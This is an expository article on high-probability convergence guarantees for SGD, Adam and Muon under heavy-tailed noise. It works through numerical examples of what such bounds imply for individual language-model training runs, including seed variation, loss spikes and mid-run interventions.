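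*High Probability Convergence of Adam Under Unbounded Gradients and Affine Variance Noise* (2023) proves a bound with logarithmic dependence on δ that requires neither bounded gradients nor prior knowledge of the problem's constants. Hong and Lin (2024), in *On Convergence of Adam for Stochastic Optimization under Relaxed Assumptions*, generalise the noise condition to

E[exp(‖ξ_t‖² / (σ_0² + σ_1²‖∇f(x_t)‖^q)) | past] ≤ e, with q < 4

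The noise scale can grow with the gradient, as in the nanoGPT measurements, but the noise must have sub-Gaussian tails at every point. With β_2 = 1 − c/T for a constant c, the average squared gradient norm is at most of order poly(log(T/δ))/√T.

The polynomial is large. Tracing the terms of the theorem for q ≤ 2 gives a bound that contains the seventh power of log(dT/δ) and the third power of d. With d = 1 and every constant set to 1, the bound is about 7 × 10⁵ after a million steps at δ = 0.01, and it falls below 1 only after about 10²⁵ steps. It also depends on β_2, because the full logarithm is log(dT/(δβ_2^T)). For T = 10⁶, setting β_2 to the usual 0.999 instead of 1 − 1/T adds 1,000 to a logarithm of about 18.

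The dimension factor is avoidable. *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions* (2023) bounds the number of gradients Adam needs to reach a gradient norm of ε. When the noise is bounded, the bound is of order ε^(−4) and does not depend on d. Under sub-Gaussian noise, it has an extra factor of log^3.25(1/ε).

### Adam when only the variance is finite

Under a variance bound alone, Adam's dependence on δ is a power, but a smaller one than SGD's. Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, prove for L-smooth non-convex f that with probability at least 1 − δ

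(1/T) Σ ‖∇f(x_t)‖² ≤ order 1/√(δT)

up to logarithms, with β_2 = 1 − 1/T and a step size proportional to 1/√T. For SGD with any constant step size they construct problems on which the same average is at least of order 1/(δ√T) with probability δ.

The first stage of the proof bounds the sum of squared gradients weighted by the adaptive step sizes. As in AdaGrad, each squared gradient is divided by a total that includes it, so the sum of the squared lengths of Adam's steps is at most logarithmic. The weighted sum is then at most of order log⁶(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ. The second stage removes the weights, which introduces the power of δ. The step sizes are proportional to 1/√v_t, and with β_2 = 1 − 1/T, v_t is at most its starting value plus the average squared gradient over the whole run. The noise part of that average has mean at most σ², so by Markov's inequality it is below σ²/δ with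 probability 1 − δ. The square root of this bound is σ/√δ, so the smallest weight can be lower than usual by a factor of order 1/√δ.

The table gives the leading terms for smooth non-convex f, finite variance and T = 10⁶, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the average squared gradient | δ = 0.01 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1/(δ√T) | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Adam | 1/√(δT) | 0.01 | 1 |
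| Clipped or normalised SGD | 1/√T | 0.001 | 0.001 |

A better proof would not remove the 1/√δ. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-dimensional problem that shows why. With probability of order δ, one very large gradient raises v_t and makes the steps so short that the run stays on a slope for a constant fraction of its length.

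With the usual β_1 = 0.9 and β_2 = 0.999, the same mechanism is milder. A single gradient can move a coordinate by at most about 32η in total, because it raises √v_t to at least √0.001 times its size. Plain SGD has no such limit. If the gradient is 1,000 times larger than usual, √v_t rises about 32-fold, and steps in that coordinate stay noticeably shorter for about 7,000 steps. In the theorem the memory lasts for the whole run, so the slowdown does too. The drawback of a shorter memory is that, for a fixed β_2, the bound of Jin, Liang and Zou contains a term that doesn't shrink with T.

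For p < 2 the guarantees are weaker still. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves that plain Adam converges to a relaxed kind of stationary point. For p = 2 the number of steps grows like ε^(−6.5). The exponents have 3p − 4 in the denominator, so the result needs p > 4/3, and Zhang and Lin measured lower indices in some feed-forward matrices.

Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. The theorems above do not include this weight decay. A 2025 result by Li, Dong and Lin covers AdamW, but bounds the gradient in expectation.

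### Muon

Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once. It averages recent gradients into a matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ and steps along UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. The length of a step therefore doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, and a very large gradient can do harm only by changing the direction of the average.

Zhang and Lin show that, under p-th moment noise, a batched version of Muon needs order min(m, n) · ε^(−(3p−2)/(p−1)) stochastic gradients to bring the expected gradient norm for an m × n matrix down to ε, where the norm is the sum of the singular values. They also prove that no method using only stochastic gradients can improve on this order when the larger dimension is big enough. *Muon Converges under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Iiduka, 2026) covers objectives that satisfy Hölder smoothness, a weaker condition than smoothness.

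There seems to be no high-probability theorem for Muon itself. Markov's inequality is a poor substitute, because it requires the expected norm to be smaller by a factor of δ. The number of gradients grows like ε^(−4) even for p = 2, so it is multiplied by 1/δ⁴, or 10⁸ at δ = 0.01. The most similar methods with such guarantees are sign-based methods, which replace each coordinate of the gradient, rather than each singular value, with ±1. *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) proves high-probability bounds for them and tests one on a language model with 130 million parameters.

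### Shuffled data

Training code usually shuffles the dataset, goes through it without repeats, and shuffles again for the next pass (epoch). With this method, called random reshuffling, the noise no longer has mean zero given the past draws. In the first section's dataset with gradients 3 and −1, a first draw of 3 forces the second to be −1, so the second draw's noise is −2.

The dependence between draws helps the method because the noise cancels. At a fixed point, the noise over a complete epoch sums to exactly zero. After m of n draws, the variance of the sum is (n − m)/(n − 1) times what independent draws would give, so the variance rises until the middle of the epoch and then returns to zero. Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality also holds for sampling without replacement, so the partial sums stay of order √n within an epoch.

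Because the parameters move during the epoch, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose every example's loss is L-smooth with gradients of norm at most G. Within one epoch the parameters move at most ηnG, each gradient changes by at most LηnG, and the total update differs from a full gradient step of length ηn‖∇f(x)‖ by at most Lη²n²G. A proof can therefore treat the epoch as one step of gradient descent with a small error, and use concentration only to show that the parameters move less within the epoch than the worst-case bound.

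*High Probability Guarantees for Random Reshuffling* (2023) gives a high-probability guarantee for SGD with random reshuffling on smooth non-convex f. The number of gradients SGD needs matches the best bound in expectation up to a logarithmic factor. The paper also gives a stopping rule that the user can compute during the run. The Adam theorems above each assume a fresh independent draw at every step, so they do not apply to training on shuffled data for several epochs.

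The difficulty can disappear when training makes only one pass through the data. If the examples are independent draws from some source, a shuffled pass through them is streaming learning, and the gradient noise, measured against the average loss over the source, has mean zero given the past. Pretraining a language model on one pass of web text comes close to this, except that neighbouring passages from one document are not independent.

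### Smoothness and a single noise scale

Most of these theorems require one L for the whole parameter space. Even f(x) = x⁴ fails this, since its second derivative 12x² has no upper limit. A weaker condition lets the curvature grow with the gradient. For all x and y at distance at most 1/L_1,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ (L_0 + L_1‖∇f(x)‖^q) ‖x − y‖

For x⁴ and q = 1, the matching bound on the second derivative is 12x² ≤ 16 + 4|x|³, which holds for every x. Hong and Lin report that many objectives, especially in training large language models, satisfy the relaxed condition but not ordinary smoothness.

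Relaxing the smoothness assumption makes the proofs circular, as unbounded iterates did. A step is safe only if the local curvature is moderate, which requires a moderate gradient, which requires that earlier steps were safe. The remedy is similar, since the proofs analyse the run only until it strays. For Adam, this gives up some of the freedom from tuning. Hong and Lin prove a polylogarithmic bound for every q < 2, but their step size now depends on the constants of the problem. Jin, Cheng and colleagues assume only that the noise has a finite second moment, which may grow with the loss and the gradient. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average squared gradient is of order d/√(δT) + d²/T up to logarithms, and the step size shrinks by a factor of order log(1/δ).

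These conditions still exclude simple networks if they must hold for all weights. Take a network with weights u and v and output uv, and let the target be 1 + s or 1 − s with equal chance. The loss on one example is (uv − target)²/2. On the curve uv = 1, the average loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, but its largest curvature is u² + v². The stochastic gradient there is ±s(v, u), so the noise has length s√(u² + v²). Both the curvature and the noise are unbounded along the curve, so no fixed σ works. Letting the noise scale grow with the gradient or the suboptimality doesn't help, because both are zero on the curve. A theorem for this network would first have to show that u² + v² stays bounded during the run.

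## What does a high-probability bound promise about a single training run?

If the assumptions of a high-probability theorem hold, a run that has not yet started has at most a δ chance of exceeding the stated limit. This probability is over the random draws in the theorem, usually the examples sampled at each step, with the starting weights fixed. The true failure rate may be much lower than δ.

### After the run

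The probability δ does not carry over to a run whose loss curve someone has already seen. Let A be anything the curve might show, such as a sudden jump in the loss. The chance that a run both fails and shows A is at most δ, so

P(failure | A) ≤ δ / P(A)

If δ = 0.01 and one run in twenty shows a jump, then a run with a jump violates the bound with probability at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If only one run in 200 shows a jump, the same formula gives 0.01/0.005 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

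The probability that a particular run has failed depends on how often failed and successful runs show the jump. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that 90% of failed runs and 5% of successful runs show a jump. Then the probability of failure is 15% for a run with a jump and 0.1% for a run without one. Both figures are consistent with δ = 0.01, but the 90% and the 5% don't come from the theorem.

Measuring a finished model tells us more about it. Suppose we test its accuracy on n randomly chosen questions that played no part in training the model or in choosing it over others. By Hoeffding's inequality, the result is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the model's accuracy on all questions of that kind, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 questions and δ = 0.01, this margin is 1.6 percentage points. The probability is over the choice of questions, with the model fixed.

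### Many runs

A guarantee for one run weakens when we apply it to many. If 100 independent runs each fail with probability 0.01, at least one of them fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Runs that share a data order are not independent, so for them we only have the union bound. It shows that the probability of at least one failure is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is true of any probability.

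To cover all 100 runs at once with probability 0.99, we can set δ = 0.0001 for each. Under sub-Gaussian noise, this loosens the bound only modestly. In the convex theorem of Liu and colleagues with G = σ, the bound on each run rises by about 30%.

### The non-convex bound in numbers

For smooth non-convex objectives, the theorem of Liu and colleagues limits the average squared gradient norm along the run to

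2Δ₁L/T + 5σ√(Δ₁L/T) + 12σ² log(1/δ)/T

where Δ₁ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower bound on f. Take Δ₁ = 10, L = 100, σ = 1, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01. The value of Δ₁ is roughly right for a language model, because one that spreads its predictions evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of log 50,000, or about 10.8. The other values are only illustrative.

The three terms are 0.02, 0.5 and about 0.0006, so the limit is 0.52. Lowering δ barely raises this limit. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the last term is still only 0.0017, and it would match the middle term only at a δ of about 10⁻¹⁸¹⁰. With the same constants, the expectation bound of Ghadimi and Lan gives 0.30, which Markov's inequality turns into a limit of 30 at δ = 0.01.

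The limit depends much more on L and σ, which nobody knows for a deep network. The next table shows the limit for different values of L and σ, with the other values unchanged.

| L | σ | 2Δ₁L/T | 5σ√(Δ₁L/T) | 12σ² log(1/δ)/T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.0006 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.055 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 264 | 0.02 | 132 | 39 | 171 |

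The last row uses the norm constant of the dataset in which one example in a million has a gradient 1,000 larger than the rest. The standard deviation of that noise is only about 1, so an experimenter who estimated σ from a modest sample would probably use the first row. Curvature measurements have a similar weakness, because they cover only the points measured, while the theorem requires one L for the whole space.

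### What the limit applies to

Even if the constants were right, we could infer little about the model's quality from an average squared gradient norm of 0.52. At a point where the squared gradient norm is 0.52, smoothness guarantees that one exact gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least 0.52/(2L), or 0.0026. The loss at that point could still be close to 10.

The bound also applies to the average squared gradient norm over the path, while users keep the final checkpoint. At least half of the points visited have a squared gradient norm of at most 1.04, but the last point need not be one of them. The same proof bounds the final loss gap by about 25, 2.5 times the initial gap. If training reuses a stored dataset, the bound doesn't cover the loss on new data.

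A model's abilities can change without any visible change in the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, gives an example. At one checkpoint, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics) fell by about 28 and 15 points, with no corresponding spike in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. Someone who stopped training at the earlier checkpoint would have kept a much worse model than the loss curve suggested.

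A guarantee for a single δ also places no limit on how bad the failing runs are. Some theorems, however, such as the non-convex bound, hold for every δ with the same step size. With the constants in the first row of the table, the non-convex bound implies that the average exceeds 0.55 with probability at most e⁻²⁵⁰. If a run did exceed 0.55, it would be sensible to conclude that an assumption or a constant was wrong. We cannot draw this conclusion when the step size or clipping threshold depends on δ, because the theorem then gives a bound at only one δ for each setting.

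### Training the same model several times

Researchers can directly measure how much runs differ by repeating them with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined the starting weights and the contents of the batches, and each of the 50 runs took 143,000 steps.

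Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs of the largest model, which were the only runs in which the loss spiked. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) later found that one of these two runs also behaved differently in an analysis of which training data influenced the model. Seeds with similar accuracy still produced different models. Their agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

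The weight statistics in the two outlier runs began to deviate long before their accuracy fell. An early warning would still have been difficult, because Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably from these statistics.

Two outliers in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 56% for the true outlier rate. Ten runs without an outlier, as at each of the smaller sizes, are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail would take 299 runs without a failure. A seed study estimates the usual spread across runs directly, without assumptions about the noise, but it can't check a guarantee at δ = 0.01, and its results apply only to the model, data and settings tested.

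The randomness in a seed study can also differ from the randomness in a theorem, because the study may vary the starting weights, which an SGD theorem holds constant. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation of the final score was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, and 1.75 points on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems.

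*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss of a 300-million-parameter model varies between training runs. Over five runs each, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third, so these values are indistinguishable. Only the experiment that varied the data order alone resembles the setting of the theorems.

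Variation between seeds can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that chance alone can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a training method on a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The method's effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a gain or a loss.

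Researchers repeat runs less often as models grow, although a bad run then costs the most. *ReScraper* (2026) measured seed variation only on its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and calls this common practice. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most settings, up to 3.1 billion parameters. In one setting at 1.3 billion, one of the three runs diverged. In Part 4.2 of the *Physics* series, Allen-Zhu puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens at about $100,000. The experiments use two or three learning rates for each model instead of repeating seeds. This shows whether a conclusion holds in a second run, but it doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from chance.

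### Loss spikes in large runs

Records of large runs do show instability within a run, most commonly loss spikes, which are sharp and usually brief jumps in the training loss. *K2-Horizon* counts an episode whenever the loss rises more than five typical fluctuations above its recent median. Pre-training of the 375-billion-parameter model took 450,000 steps. The path that led to the final model contained 154 episodes, and discarded branches contained another 222. The team rolled the run back to a checkpoint before the latest one 40 times, by up to 4,217 steps, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a spike.

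Spikes differ widely in their effects. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biological sequences and text, compared checkpoints before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same validation loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with 300 billion parameters, warns that spikes lasting many steps can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing.

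Spikes are not inevitable either. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a large run with none and credits its normalisation layers and initialisation. In *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, nearly all spikes came in the first 40% of training, while in K2-Horizon they continued throughout. The team suspects the cause was K2-Horizon's learning rate, which stayed at its peak for all of pre-training in all but the smallest model.

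A run with many spikes can still satisfy a high-probability bound on an average. If the squared gradient norm is 100 times its average for four steps, the average over 100,000 steps rises by only 0.4%. The bound therefore does little to rule out a spike when the user saves the model.

### Changing the run while it is under way

The theorems describe a procedure that someone fixes in advance and doesn't change during training. Large training runs rarely work this way. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team that trained Google's PaLM model saw about 20 spikes, and each time it went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that triggered the spike. The team behind Meta's OPT model lowered the learning rate before restarting.

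Some interventions are easy to analyse. Suppose a team abandons any run that spikes and restarts from scratch with fresh draws until a run finishes without a spike. By the formula for P(failure | A), the finished run fails with probability at most δ divided by the probability that a run has no spikes. If half of all runs spike, this bound is 2δ.

Going back to a checkpoint or lowering the learning rate starts a new process, and the theorem can apply again from that point. Suppose the loss gap is 2 after 50,000 steps, and the team chooses a new step size for the remaining 50,000. With L = 100, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01 as before, the non-convex bound limits the average squared gradient norm over the rest of the run to 0.33. Each restart has its own chance of failure, so a plan that allows up to 40 restarts needs δ = 0.00025 for each to keep the total at most 0.01. The theorem also requires fresh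 draws after a restart, so it does not cover replaying the same batches.

A run's chance of failure also depends on its history. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. After the team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again. Resuming from step 196,000 got the run past this point. For a run resumed from step 199,500, the chance of another spike was far higher than a small δ chosen before training.

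Skipping batches is a more serious change, because the remaining noise may no longer have mean zero. In the dataset from the first section with gradients 3 and −1, a rule that skips every gradient with magnitude above 2 would keep only −1, and SGD would move uphill. The method in *Every FLOP Counts* reduces this problem by returning the skipped data to later batches. It also lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

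Stopping early is also a change if the user decides when to stop by watching the loss, and it requires a bound that holds simultaneously at every step.

### What the bounds are useful for

High-probability bounds are more useful for decisions made before a run than for judging one afterwards. We can use them to compare algorithms under the same assumptions, even if nobody knows the constants. Under finite variance, for example, they give a better guarantee for clipped SGD than for plain SGD when δ is small. We can likewise use van Parys's failure exponents to rank step-size schedules.

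The bounds can also guide the choice of step size. Liu and colleagues give a second version of their non-convex theorem for users who don't know T, with step size 1/(L√t) at step t. It limits the average squared gradient norm to

(2Δ₁L + 3σ²(1 + log T) + 12σ² log(1/δ)) / √T

With the earlier constants, this is 6.6 instead of 0.52. Most of the difference comes from the first term, because these steps are very short for a problem with so little noise. The rule for known T uses longer steps, but it requires Δ₁ and σ as well as L.

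Similarly, suppose that averaging five gradients per step reduces σ by a factor of √5, and that we keep the total number of gradients at 100,000. The run then has 20,000 steps, and the limit rises only from 0.52 to 0.60. With batches of 25, the limit is 1.0. Larger batches therefore save steps while barely raising the limit, until 2Δ₁L/T becomes comparable to the noise term.

At δ = 0.01, the clipping threshold recommended for convex problems with finite variance clips at most about five gradients per run on average. The largest K2-Horizon model used a fixed threshold of 1.0, which clipped more than 3,000 steps in the first phase of pre-training, about 1.5% of the total for that phase. The theorem doesn't cover language models, so this doesn't prove that the threshold was too low. But clipping this often does more than remove a few extreme gradients, and a theorem about rare clipping can't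 justify it.

Finally, a theorem's assumptions help to find out why a run failed. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied runs that look healthy for a long time and then diverge for good. They trained models with 404 million parameters for about 12 times the usual number of tokens, at a range of learning rates, including very high ones. Two runs had almost the same loss for most of training, and then the one with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate and never recovered.

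The failure came from rounding error, which the theorems ignore because they assume exact arithmetic without stating it. A language model's last layer produces one score (a logit) for each possible next token, and the Adam-type optimiser made these scores drift to large values. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing in exact arithmetic, because only the differences between scores matter. In 16-bit arithmetic, large scores have large rounding errors, which swamp those differences. In tests on a smaller model, lower precision made the failure happen earlier, and computing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic prevented it for the whole run. Training that layer by SGD with momentum also prevented it, because SGD with momentum does not cause the drift.
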